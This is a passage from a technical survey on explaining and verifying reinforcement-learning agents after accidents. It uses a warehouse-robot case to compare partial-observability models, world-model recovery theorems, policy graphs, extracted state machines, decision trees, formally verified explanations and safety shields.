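These guarantees cover only sampling error. If the state leaves out something important, such as brake temperature, or the environment has changed since the trials, the true values may lie outside all the intervals.

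### What the robot could observe

A model of the aisle may include a worker whom the robot could not see. A partially observable MDP represents this by adding observations and the probability of each one in each state. The agent chooses its actions based on the observations and can only estimate the true state.

Suppose a worker is in the aisle on 5 per cent of trips and the camera misses 20 per cent of workers, but never reports one who isn't there. When the camera shows an empty aisle, the chance that someone is in it is 0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95), or about 1 per cent. If the robot keeps its speed and brakes only once it sees the worker at near-fast, its crash probability is about 0.002 given what it could know at far, and 0.2 given that the worker was there. Both figures are correct. The higher one describes the danger to the worker, and the lower one suggests that the inquiry should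 look at the camera.

Models of this kind take more computation. When Cano Córdoba allowed for sensors that reported the cars' positions 1.5 seconds late, computing the safety system for the crossing took 167 seconds instead of 1.5. *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models* (2022) uses automata learning for an agent that can observe only part of the environment's state and at first knows only which actions it can take.

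The calculation above shows what a well-informed robot would have inferred from its camera. The trained robot may have learned something different about workers and floors, or nothing about them.

### Recovering a world model from a policy

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, an outsider can recover a model of its environment from its policy. People use the term "world model" loosely, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, but here it means an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities.

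The agent in the theorem receives a goal along with the state. A goal is a sequence of steps or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest one. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem also requires a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities, at least two actions and a way to get from any state to any other. The agent must see the full state and must not randomise its actions.

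The method offers the agent a series of bets. To find the crash probability of late braking, an investigator could use a simulated robot that starts again after each run. The goal is either to press a left button and then crash at most k times in 100 attempts at late braking, or to press a right button and then crash more than k times. A capable agent picks whichever is more likely, so its first move reveals its choice. If the crash probability is 0.2, the choice switches from right to left when k is around 20. The estimate then satisfies

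|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a depth of 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 when P is 0.2 and at most 0.015 when P is 0.01. The second bound is larger than the probability itself, so a very capable agent can still have learned nothing about rare events, including some that cause accidents. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need not have learned any of the probabilities.

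Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem's procedure recovers the real environment, because the agent could not succeed at so many goals without having learned about it. After an accident, investigators care more about the agent's mistakes about the environment. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model, right or wrong, assuming the agent acts consistently with a model. But that assumption includes much of what an investigator would want to find out. Even then, they say, the result doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

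Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that the required competence is unrealistic. They proved that a suboptimal agent without memory or randomness will fail any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. This weakens the result of Richens and colleagues less than it seems to, because their proof uses only a small set of goals, but someone would still have to check that the agent is good at those.

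Lu and colleagues also show that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour counts as good. This result is more troubling for investigators, because a manufacturer could defend a bad policy with a model that fits everything the robot did. Lu and colleagues instead certify transitions one at a time, which gave an error bound of 0.67 per cent at depth 100, compared with 5.31 per cent from the earlier theorem. But to certify a transition, they need its true probability or a good estimate from outside.

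When an agent sees only part of its environment, different hidden environments can look the same to it, so good performance no longer identifies the transition probabilities (Nayebi 2026, *What Capable Agents Must Know*). Good performance still requires the agent to have something like a memory of what is probably there but unseen. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes 2026) recovers the probabilities, but only by setting goals in terms of true states that the agent may be unable to see. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead.

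Nayebi also proved that even perfect transition probabilities do not generally determine what would have happened in a particular run under a different action. Determining that requires a structural causal model.

The warehouse robot was trained for one task and takes no goals as input, so nobody can offer it these bets. Its policy consists of three choices, which would be reasonable in many different environments. For a robot like this, the investigator has to build the model from outside evidence.

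### Who should write the model

The manufacturer usually has the training logs, the simulator and the engineers who know the brakes. It also has an interest in reporting a high failure rate for early braking, because that makes its robot look less at fault, while the injured worker's lawyers have an interest in reporting a low one.

Others can build a model without the manufacturer revealing everything. Cano Córdoba could use the Simrod simulator only as a black box. He set the starting conditions and pedal commands, ran it and read the results. An inquiry could ask for the same access, along with the logs and a working robot of the same type. An independent expert could then choose the states and run the trials, including some on the floor where the accident happened, to check the simulator's accuracy.

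The manufacturer and the worker's side should be able to challenge any state or interval with their own evidence. Where they still disagree, the expert can run the calculation with both sets of figures. In the warehouse case, they might disagree over whether early braking fails 5 or 20 per cent of the time, but braking early is safer at either figure.

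## Building and checking a model of the agent

The warehouse table lists the trained policy's choice in each of the three states. After a real accident, the investigator would have only a neural network, or perhaps only recordings of what the robot did, and would have to build an explicit model of the agent from that.

If the network is available, Gross's method from the bridge-maintenance study is the most exact, but it produces a chain of thousands of states. A computer can check this chain, but it is too large for a person to read, so researchers also build surrogates, which are simpler models that imitate a policy. The methods differ in the access they need, which matters because a manufacturer may be more willing to share recordings than the network itself.

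### Counting what the agent does

Policy graphs, which Hayes and Shah introduced in 2017, can be built from recordings alone. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, collect it in a dish and deliver it.

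The modeller first writes predicates, which describe a situation in terms a person can understand. The cooking game had ten, including what each cook is holding, whether the pot is cooking and which move leads towards the nearest onion. Each combination of predicate values is one state. A program then runs the trained agent, here for 1,500 games, and counts how often each action takes it from one state to another. If the agent visits state s 200 times, and on 150 of those visits moves right and arrives in s′, the graph gets an edge from s to s′ labelled "right" with probability 0.75.

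Domènech i Vila and colleagues use the graph to answer three questions. For "What will you do in this kind of situation?", they average over the set X of matching states, weighted by how often the agent visits each one:

P(a | X) = Σ P(a | s) P(s) / Σ P(s)

An agent holding soup and facing the delivery counter, for example, delivers it 94 per cent of the time. To answer "When do you do this?", they list the states in which the action is the most frequent. For one agent's "interact" action the list had 159 entries, and they suggest looking for the few predicates that are enough to trigger an action. To answer "Why didn't you do that?", they find similar states in which the agent usually does take the other action, and report which predicates differ. They concede that this last answer is "arguably not an explanation", though it may help someone find one.

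### Adding hypothesised desires

A policy graph gives the agent's next step but not its purpose. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) adds desires, which are a person's guesses about what the agent is trying to do. A desire d consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that would fulfil the desire in those states. For example, the desire to deliver soup consists of the states in which the agent holds soup and faces the delivery counter, and the action "interact".

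The intention value of a state is the probability that the agent, starting there, will go on to fulfil the desire:

I_d(s) = Σ P(p) × P(a_d | last state of p)

The sum runs over every path p that leads from s to a state in S_d without fulfilling the desire on the way. The program works backwards from S_d and stops when the amounts it passes back become negligible, usually below 0.0001. The user sets a commitment threshold C, and the program attributes an intention to the agent only where the value reaches C.

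Suppose the investigator guesses that the warehouse robot has a desire to brake when a worker is near. The robot always brakes at near-fast, and far always leads to near-fast, so the intention value at far is 1. The graph would therefore attribute to the robot a firm intention to brake for the worker while it wrongly keeps its speed. This is accurate, but it leaves out how much safer the robot could have been, a comparison that Cano Córdoba's intention quotient makes.

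Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use these values to answer three more questions. In one state of the cooking game, the answer to "What do you intend to do?" was to deliver soup, with a value of 0.82, and the answer to "How?" was to interact, move right, move down and interact again. The program finds this plan by repeatedly choosing the next state with the highest intention value, so the plan shows the most favourable route and leaves out setbacks. A second version samples many routes and sorts them into successes and failures.

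For "Why this action?", the program calculates how much the action is expected to raise the intention value:

Σ P(s′ | a, s) × I_d(s′) − I_d(s)

In the same example, the reason for interacting was a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01. The increase is small because the value of a state is already an average over what the agent does next. If the agent always takes the same action in a state outside S_d, the expected increase is exactly zero. That is the case for the warehouse robot at far, so this calculation could not explain the decision most important to the inquiry.

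Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure interpretability as the share of time the agent spends in states with an attributed intention. They measure reliability as the average intention value in those states, weighted by how often the agent visits them. A higher threshold for attributing an intention raises reliability and lowers interpretability, because fewer states qualify and their intention values are higher on average.

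In a kitchen where a counter separates the cooks, one trained agent had an attributed intention 77 per cent of the time (its interpretability) and a 91 per cent chance of fulfilling it (its reliability), using a threshold of 0.5 for attributing intentions. In a simpler kitchen, interpretability was only 15 per cent for agents that specialised in delivering soup, because they seemed idle most of the time. An agent that moved at random also had high reliability, but only in states that it occupied less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so high reliability means little when interpretability is low.

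Both measures are also calculated from the graph's own probabilities, so a graph built on a poor description of the state can still do well on them. In the divided kitchen, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested graphs of one agent by letting them play in its place. A graph without the partner's position scored 0 points, compared with 108 for the agent itself, while a graph that included it did about as well as the agent. Yet interpretability and reliability were nearly the same for both graphs.

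Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, built a graph from 830 recorded driving scenes of about 20 seconds each, without access to the vehicle's software. They included unsafe desires, such as ignoring pedestrians, which they defined as doing anything other than braking when a pedestrian is ahead and the car is moving at medium or high speed. An accident investigator could likewise define a suspected behaviour as a desire and test for it. The data did not include the colour of traffic lights, so they treated every light as red, and a car that rightly drove through on green would count as failing to stop.

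### Agents with memory

A basic policy graph relates the agent's action to the present situation. But many agents use recurrent neural networks, which have a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step and that can hold information about the past. A robot with such a network might keep braking for a worker its camera lost sight of a second ago, or it might speed up again at once. A graph whose predicates ignore the past would not distinguish the two cases.

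In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) turned recurrent policy networks into finite-state machines. Their method needs access to the network's internal values. They ran the trained policy and recorded its hidden states and the features it computed from each observation. They then trained small networks to compress these records into codes of −1s, 0s and 1s, and to reconstruct the records from the codes. Finally, they inserted the small networks into the policy, so that its hidden states and observation features had to pass through these codes.

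Only a limited number of codes occur in practice, so the result can be written as a table that gives an action for each memory state and the next memory state for each pair of memory state and observation. A standard algorithm then merges the states that behave identically. Three memory states and ten observations were enough to represent a policy that played Pong perfectly. The tables for some other Atari games showed that the network made no real use of its memory. For other games, the network made no real use of its observations and was in effect playing a fixed sequence of moves, which would be a serious concern in a warehouse robot.

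Merging states can hide differences that matter to investigators. If a robot stops both for workers and for closed doors, and moves off again on the same signal, the algorithm would merge the two kinds of stop. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, therefore started from the unmerged machine and simplified it only in ways that kept the policy's key decision points.

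More recent work extracts these machines so that a model checker can verify them. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two methods. One uses Alergia, the algorithm on which IoAlergia builds, and the other trains a new network with a coded hidden state. Both match the original policy's decisions on sampled training runs, so neither uses evidence about situations those runs missed. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) states that the way the original network was trained biases any experiment comparing extraction methods.

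### Trees, programs and rules

For an agent without memory, a decision tree is often easier to read. The modeller records the network's action in many states and fits a tree of simple questions that predicts the action. VIPER, a 2018 method, extracts trees from successful networks so that people can read and verify them. Other researchers train an agent as a tree from the start, or write its policy as a short program in a language designed for the task. Such an agent needs no surrogate, but this approach does not help explain a network that has already caused an accident. Trees are also less practical in complex environments, where one that performs well is usually enormous.

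Even a large decision tree gives a short explanation of a single action, since it uses only the questions on the path from the root to that action. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses these paths to infer what an agent may be trying to do. In a simulated rescue, one path included a question about whether any rooms were unexplored but none about the rubble in view, which suggested that the agent was exploring. The paper warns that a tree does not explicitly model causes.

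Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, learn if-then rules from recorded behaviour. For each recorded step, their program receives the facts the agent could observe, the action it took and the actions it did not take. It then searches for the shortest set of rules that fits these examples. One of their tests was a simulated warehouse with an 11-by-10 grid, where two robots fetch shelves. Two of the 32 shelves are wanted at any time.

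Some of the learned rules make sense. A robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a wanted shelf is at most one cell to the north, and it turns right if it is carrying a wanted shelf and a delivery point lies to the east. But under another rule, a robot moves forward whenever it is carrying a wanted shelf and sees the other robot to the east. This rule has no obvious reason and may reflect a coincidence in the recordings.

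Veronese and colleagues measure the rules' fit by their activation rate, which is the share of the agent's actions that the rules would also have produced. During training the rate rose from about 8 per cent to almost 30 per cent. It was higher for picking up and putting down shelves than for moving around, and it fell when they applied the same rules to larger warehouses.

The activation rate can also overstate how well a set of rules describes the agent. It does not fall when the rules recommend several actions at once, so a set that recommended every action in every state would score 100 per cent. An investigator would also need to know how often the rules recommend an action that the agent does not take.

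### Defining a behaviour as a number

These models describe a policy as a whole, but an investigator may want to ask about one recurring pattern. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, define a behaviour measure as any function m that takes a policy and returns a number. The number is higher when the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. To measure tailgating, for example, they take a fixed set D of observations in which the agent's car is close behind another, and average the probability that it does not slow down:

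m(π) = average over o in D of [1 − π(slow down | o)]

Rachum and colleagues give the example of warehouse robots that drove towards each other at high speed and swerved at the last moment. An explanation of one near miss might fit only the circumstances of that episode and leave the recurring behaviour unexplained.

Sometimes a pattern of actions needs explaining, rather than any single action. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that plays "The Final Countdown" for 10 per cent of requests. Any one of those choices might be reasonable, but playing the song that often is clearly a fault.

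An investigator can calculate a behaviour measure from the policy's action probabilities without running the environment, but the result depends on which observations the investigator chooses. For example, if the behaviour is "keeps its speed with a worker ahead", the warehouse robot's measure is 0.5 over the two states in its logs, far and near-fast, and 0.67 if the investigator adds near-slow. Similarly, a measure of overtaking based on a car that pulls out 20 metres behind another may give a misleadingly low score to a car that pulls out at 10 metres.

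Rachum and colleagues show how three existing methods could explain a high score by tracing it to training data, to features of the observation, or to the smallest change in the policy that would lower it. So far, they have provided a precise way to state the question but have not implemented any of these methods.

### How fidelity misleads

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate matches the policy it stands for. One way to measure it is to run the surrogate as an agent and compare its score with the policy's. Gimenez-Abalos (2024) argues in *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* that if the two score equally well, their behaviour must be similar enough in the respects that matter for the task.

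This test can find faults. Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, built policy graphs for CartPole, a task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. Their first graph had ten predicates and often let the pole fall. They concluded that the predicates could not describe a pole that leans but stays stable because the cart is moving. After they added two predicates to describe this case, the graph succeeded in 78.16 per cent of runs, compared with 78.65 per cent for the original agents.

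But the graph and the original agent did not behave alike. Across the same starting positions, the correlation between how much each moved the cart was only 0.26. Climent and colleagues concluded that the graph gives a rough account of the agent's general strategy but may not explain every run. This is a serious weakness for an accident inquiry, which is about one run.

A surrogate can also score better than the agent it imitates. In the cooking game, Domènech i Vila and colleagues built deterministic surrogates, which always took the agent's most frequent action, and stochastic ones, which chose among its actions with the recorded probabilities. In two of the five kitchens, the deterministic surrogates consistently beat the original agents, perhaps because they left out occasional mistakes. If one of those mistakes caused the accident, an investigator would not find it in such a surrogate.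 In another kitchen, the deterministic surrogate failed, while the stochastic one did almost as well as the original agent.

Another measure is the probability the graph assigns to the original agent's recorded runs. In all five kitchens, the graphs with the fewest predicates did best on this measure. A cruder description has fewer possible next states, so its predictions are easier to get right but contain less information.

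### The state missing from the logs

A surrogate can match every recorded action and still be wrong in the situations that matter. Suppose an investigator fits a decision tree to the warehouse robot's logs. In the logs, the robot always keeps its speed when far from the worker and always brakes when near, so the tree only has to test whether the worker is near.

| State | In the logs | Trained policy | Tree fitted to the logs |
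|---|---|---|---|
| far | yes | keep | keep |
| near-fast | yes | brake | brake |
| near-slow | never | keep | brake |

The tree's fidelity on the logs is 100 per cent. The investigator then asks what would have happened if the robot had braked at far. The tree predicts that the robot would also have braked at near-slow, giving a crash probability of 0.02. Under the real policy, the robot keeps its speed at near-slow, so the probability would have been 0.11. The tree therefore understates the crash probability by a factor of more than five and does not show the fault at near-slow.

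A policy graph can make the same mistake. Domènech i Vila and colleagues' ten predicates allow about 37 million combinations, though many cannot occur, and their graphs contained 900 to 8,566 states. When a surrogate reaches a state missing from its graph, it uses the action probabilities of a state that differs in only one predicate. If no such state exists, it acts at random. For near-slow, the closest state in the logs is near-fast, so the surrogate would brake.

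Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found a real case of this in the cooking game. An agent holding soup was next to the delivery counter but facing a counter with an onion on it. It repeatedly tried to interact with the onion and turned from side to side without delivering the soup. Their graph had no data on this state, and they suspect that the agent had never encountered it in training either.

The best remedy is to query the network directly. The investigator can start a simulator at near-slow, or override the robot's command at far and let the network control the rest of the run. The sensor readings must be realistic, since an artificial camera image could produce a different action. To improve the surrogate, the investigator can let it control the simulated robot, record the action the network would choose in each state the surrogate reaches, and refit the surrogate to those actions. Logs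 from early training are less useful because they show what earlier versions of the policy did.

Rachum and colleagues warn that a policy may choose arbitrary actions for observations it never encounters. The answer at near-slow might therefore show nothing about what the robot learned. It is still the right answer about what would have happened, because the robot would have taken that action even if it was arbitrary.

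If the manufacturer refuses access to the network, the investigator can treat the action at near-slow as unknown. The crash probability after early braking is 0.02 if the robot would have braked again, 0.11 if it would not, and in between if it would have chosen at random. All of these are below 0.2, so the investigator can show from the logs and the environment model that early braking would have reduced the risk, though not by how much.

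### Whether a surrogate explains only itself

Some critics object that explaining a surrogate does not explain the agent. Koul and colleagues say that machines extracted separately from a network are "only a proxy" for its behaviour, and Gimenez-Abalos warns that even a clear explanation may be a "confabulation" of the method that produced it.

The objection is strongest when it concerns the agent's reasons for acting. Suppose the warehouse network brakes when it detects a yellow line on the floor, and workers usually stand just beyond that line. A tree that tests the distance to the worker would predict the same actions in the logs, but it would give a false explanation of why the robot braked. It would also fail to predict what the robot would do if a worker stood somewhere else.

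The objection is weaker against claims about what the agent did. If a policy graph shows that the robot braked on all 1,000 visits to near-fast, that is a count of the real robot's actions. The count could still mislead if the predicates put different situations, such as wet and dry floors, into one state.

Koul and colleagues partly avoid the problem by inserting their codes into the network. But the codes do not reproduce the original values perfectly, and in some cases the researchers had to train the altered network further. The machine therefore describes a network slightly different from the one that controlled the robot.

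An investigator can instead test the surrogate's predictions on the original network. The tree fitted to the logs predicts that the robot brakes whenever a worker is near, regardless of the robot's speed, and a single query to the network at near-slow would refute this. If the tree's predictions matched the network's actions on that query and many others like it, the investigator would have good grounds to rely on the tree in similar situations.

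Gimenez-Abalos also suggests replacing the network with the surrogate, so that the surrogate's explanations describe the system making the decisions. The surrogate might perform worse than the network, and the replacement would not explain an accident that the network had already caused.

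## Explaining why the agent chose one action

The warehouse inquiry centres on one decision, the robot's choice at far to keep its speed. People who ask why it did so may want to know which sensor readings led to the action, how the action compared with braking, or why the robot did not do what they expected, and each of these questions needs its own method.

### Inputs that guarantee an action

An abductive explanation is a set of input features that, held fixed, guarantees the same action whatever the other features are. Suppose the network N received the input v and chose action c. A set of features E explains the choice if

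for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in E, then N(x) = c

Fixing the values of all features always guarantees the action, so researchers look for smaller sets that also guarantee it. An explanation is minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer features. A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose values can be changed to produce a different action while all other features stay fixed.

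A hypothetical delivery robot has three yes-or-no inputs: whether its camera sees a person, whether a floor marker shows a crossing, and whether its laser scanner detects something close ahead. It brakes if the scanner detects something, or if the camera sees a person and the marker shows a crossing. One day all three inputs are "yes" and it brakes.

| Inputs held at "yes" | Could the robot fail to brake? |
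|---|---|
| scanner | no |
| camera and marker | no |
| camera only | yes, if the marker and scanner change to "no" |
| marker only | yes, if the camera and scanner change to "no" |

The braking has two minimal abductive explanations, {scanner} and {camera, marker}, and {scanner} is the minimum because it has fewer features. The minimal contrastive explanations are {marker, scanner} and {camera, scanner}. Every abductive explanation shares a feature with every contrastive one, because otherwise changing the contrastive features could change the action while the features that guarantee it stayed fixed.

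*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple algorithm for finding a minimal explanation, a set of input features whose values guarantee the action and from which none can be dropped. The algorithm starts with every feature fixed and takes them one at a time. For each feature, it uses a verifier to check whether the action could change if this feature also varied freely. The verifier either finds an input that changes the action or proves that there is none. If there is none, the feature stays free. Otherwise the algorithm fixes it again.

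The explanation depends on the order in which the algorithm tries removing features. If it tries the camera, then the marker, then the scanner, it ends with {scanner}. If it tries the scanner first, it ends with {camera, marker}. Both explanations are correct, but a manufacturer whose camera was under suspicion would prefer the one that omits the camera. An inquiry should therefore ask for all the minimal explanations when there are few enough features to find them.

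The warehouse robot braked at near-fast. The explanation needs both "near" and "fast", because the policy maintains speed at far and at near-slow. This reveals the fault at near-slow, which never appears in the log, whereas the decision tree fitted to the logs would have given "near" as the whole reason. The definition covers every possible input, so the verifier must query the real network about situations the robot never met. The definition may also cover combinations of readings that could never occur, which makes explanations larger than necessary.

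The distance reading is a complete explanation of the decision to keep speed when the distance is far, but the inquiry can't learn from it why the network responds to that distance by keeping its speed.

### Explaining a sequence of actions

An explanation of a whole run lists the features to fix at each step so that the agent repeats all its actions. Bassan and colleagues shorten such lists with a transition relation, which states which situations can follow which, without probabilities. Suppose that whenever the delivery robot's scanner warning is on, it stays on for the next step. Fixing the scanner reading at the first step then guarantees braking at both steps, whereas separate explanations of the two steps would each list the scanner.

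The transition relation is a model of the environment. If it allows transitions that never happen, the explanation remains valid but may be too long, whereas omitting a transition that can happen may make the guarantee false.

One way to check an explanation of k steps is to join k copies of the network into one, but the verifier's running time can grow exponentially with the network's size. Bassan and colleagues instead shorten the list one step at a time, keeping all later inputs fixed. If any action then changes, the one at the current step must change first, so the verifier needs to examine only one copy of the network.

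To find the smallest explanation, the program first collects the contrastive explanations. A change in the readings at step 5 counts only if the earlier steps could have led to it, so the program works backwards and discards changes that the transition relation rules out. It then picks the smallest set that includes at least one feature from every remaining contrastive explanation. For the delivery robot's single decision, that set is {scanner}.

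They tested these methods on agents with eight inputs that move around a grid, and on agents with nine inputs that steer a small wheeled robot called TurtleBot. The runs lasted up to 14 steps on the grid and up to 8 for TurtleBot.

| Method | Grid: average size, time, share finished | TurtleBot: average size, time, share finished |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest explanation of each step, combined | 35 features, 4 s, 98.3% | 17 features, 77 s, 100% |
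| Shortening the list step by step | 18 features, 1 s, 99.7% | 6 features, 764 s, 97.1% |
| Smallest explanation overall, working backwards | 7 features, 39 s, 99.7% | 5 features, 267 s, 96.8% |

The averages include only the runs that finished within the limit of three hours per step. The search for the smallest explanation with k copies of the network finished in fewer than a third of cases. In one eight-step run on the grid, five of the 64 input values were enough to force the agent along its whole path. An inquiry can discuss four or five numbers, but the TurtleBot runs were simple. Every step except perhaps the last was a turn, which mostly shifts the laser readings along by one sensor. The relation for a robot driving down an aisle would be harder to write.

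Bassan and colleagues also tested two popular methods that rank features without formal guarantees. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs near one input, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. Each could select only as many features as the smallest valid explanation contained. For a single step on the grid, LIME's selection was a valid explanation in 15 per cent of cases and SHAP's in 2 per cent. For TurtleBot, the figures were 20 and 23 per cent. For runs of six steps, neither method produced any valid explanations. The test is hard because neither method is designed to find a set that guarantees the action, and including one unnecessary feature makes the explanation invalid. Still, an investigator who assumed the top-ranked features were the ones that made the robot act would usually be wrong.

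### Larger networks and weaker guarantees

The grid agents' networks had two layers of 8 units and the TurtleBot agents' had two of 32, whereas Gross's bridge-maintenance agent had four layers of 512. Verifying a neural network is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that finding the smallest explanation is harder still. This problem would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve NP problems instantly. Finding an explanation within a factor of roughly √n of the smallest size, where n is the number of features, is just as hard.

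*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) shows that explanations of a network's general behaviour can be computed efficiently, but that explaining one particular decision remains NP-hard even in highly simplified settings. This is a problem for accident inquiries, which often need to explain a particular decision.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reaches much larger networks by replacing exact verification with bounds on the network's outputs. If the bounds rule out a different answer, the guarantee is sound, but loose bounds can leave unnecessary features in the explanation. The bounds also show which features the program can free together. Separate checks cannot show this because, for the delivery robot, freeing either the scanner or the camera alone is safe, but freeing both is not. On a network that recognises traffic signs, the program took 7.4 seconds and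 returned 322 features on average, compared with 185 seconds and 338 features for VeriX+, the leading earlier method.

Time limits can leave features in an explanation that the verifier hasn't shown to matter. Verifiers usually stop after a minute or a few minutes, and if the verifier hasn't finished checking a feature, the standard algorithm keeps it. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) gives an example with a nine-feature medical classifier, where two of the three features in the explanation were there only because the verifier had run out of time. The paper's program labels such features "unknown" and separates them from those for which the verifier found a change of answer. It produced useful results on a network with 230,000 activations. An inquiry should insist on this distinction, since otherwise "the camera reading mattered" could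 mean only that the verifier ran out of time.

The larger networks in these two studies were image classifiers, and the guarantees covered only small changes to each pixel, such as 0.01 for the traffic signs. That covers a little sensor noise, but a worker stepping into the picture changes the pixels far more.

Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, explain a network's answer by contrast with a particular wrong answer, or foil. Most verified explanations depend on whichever wrong answer is nearest, but mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is more dangerous than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. The team's program picks the features most likely to push the network towards the foil and proves that small changes to them cannot make the foil overtake the right answer. The proof compares only those two answers,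 so a third could still win. For a robot, it could show that noise in those features would not turn "brake" into "keep", but the noise might still turn "brake" into "swerve".

### Searching outwards from one state

An investigator who can only query the policy can still find out how easily its decision would have changed. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) describes a program that starts from the state in question, changes one variable by one step, and queries the policy for its action. The program repeats this from every state where the action stays the same. This produces a connected region of states with the same action, and the nearest states where the action differs.

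They applied it to a simulated taxi whose state consists of its position, the passenger's location and the destination. When a fully trained agent picked up its passenger, the region had three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving either the taxi or the passenger changed the action, as it should. When the same agent drove south to fetch a passenger, the region had 125 states. A half-trained agent wrongly drove north from the same place, and its region had only one state.

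A larger region is therefore not always better, because the right size depends on the action. A pick-up is right in very few situations, so its region should be small, while a heading should stay the same under most changes. At near-fast in the warehouse, the region is a single state, and the search would find the fault at near-slow with one query. The search is exact, but it needs discrete variables that people can understand, and the full version becomes slow when regions are large. It may also query states that the robot could never reach.

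### The risk of each action

None of these methods shows whether an action was sensible. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares actions by what follows from them in an environment model. The risk of a state is the lowest crash probability that any policy could achieve from there, and the risk of an action is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × risk(s′)

The risk of an action a is the chance of a crash if the agent takes a now and the safest available actions afterwards. The user sets a limit on acceptable risk. A state is safe if every action is within the limit, critical if only some are, dangerous if none is, and unsafe if the crash has already happened. A shield blocks every action over the limit, except that in a dangerous state it allows only the least risky action.

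| State | Risk of keep | Risk of brake | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| far | 0.2 | 0.02 | critical | critical | safe |
| near-fast | 0.5 | 0.2 | dangerous | dangerous | critical |
| near-slow | 0.1 | 0 | critical | safe | safe |

With a limit of 0.1, the shield would have made the warehouse robot brake at far but let it keep its speed at near-slow. The overall crash probability would have been 0.11, which is over the limit, because the shield evaluates each action as if the safest actions will follow, but does not make the robot take them. With a limit of 0.05, it would have enforced braking in all three states and reduced the probability to 0.02. With a limit of 0.2, it would not have intervened. Whoever sets the limit therefore decides whether keeping speed at far counts as a mistake, so an inquiry should ask who set it and when.

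A shield is normally a large lookup table, so the paper turns it into three levels of tree. The first is a decision tree that sorts states into the four classes. In one example, a car is 4 metres behind an object, and the tree classes this state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second tree shows which actions the shield allows in such states. Here it allows only braking, because the distance is under 5 metres. The third lists the most probable runs that begin with a blocked action and end in harm, until their total probability exceeds the limit. If the car keeps its speed, the distance falls to 2 metres, and even braking then leads to a collision within two steps. For the warehouse robot, a single run with probability 0.2 exceeds the limit: keep at far, brake at near-fast, crash.

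The authors measured the trees by their number of nodes.

| Task | Entries in the shield's table | One tree for everything | First-level tree | Second-level tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

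The first-level tree classifies every state correctly, so it has none of the fidelity problems of a surrogate. Its errors come from the environment model. The trees are small partly because people supplied useful measures, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. A tree with 57 nodes may still be hard to follow, and only tests on people could settle that.

These trees explain why an action is risky, which may be unrelated to why the agent took it. The warehouse robot had no shield, and its network learned from rewards and was never trained on these risk figures.

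### What training led the agent to expect

An action's Q-value combines the rewards from all the futures that might follow it into one number. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that one cannot always recover the expected future from that number. In their example, an agent can go up or down and can earn 2 points either way. The Q-values are equal, so one cannot tell from them which route the agent was going to follow.

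One way to explain an action is to record more during training. Whenever the algorithm updates a Q-value, it also updates a belief map, which stores how often the agent expects to reach each later state and take each action there. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that state and action and adding the results gives the Q-value exactly if the agent stores its values in a table and both the Q-values and the belief map start at zero.

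Suppose training had penalised the warehouse robot by 10 for a crash, 4 for braking at far and 2 for braking later, without discounting. Its policy would then be the best one available, including its behaviour at near-slow, where braking costs 2 and saves an expected 1. The belief map for far would contain these entries:

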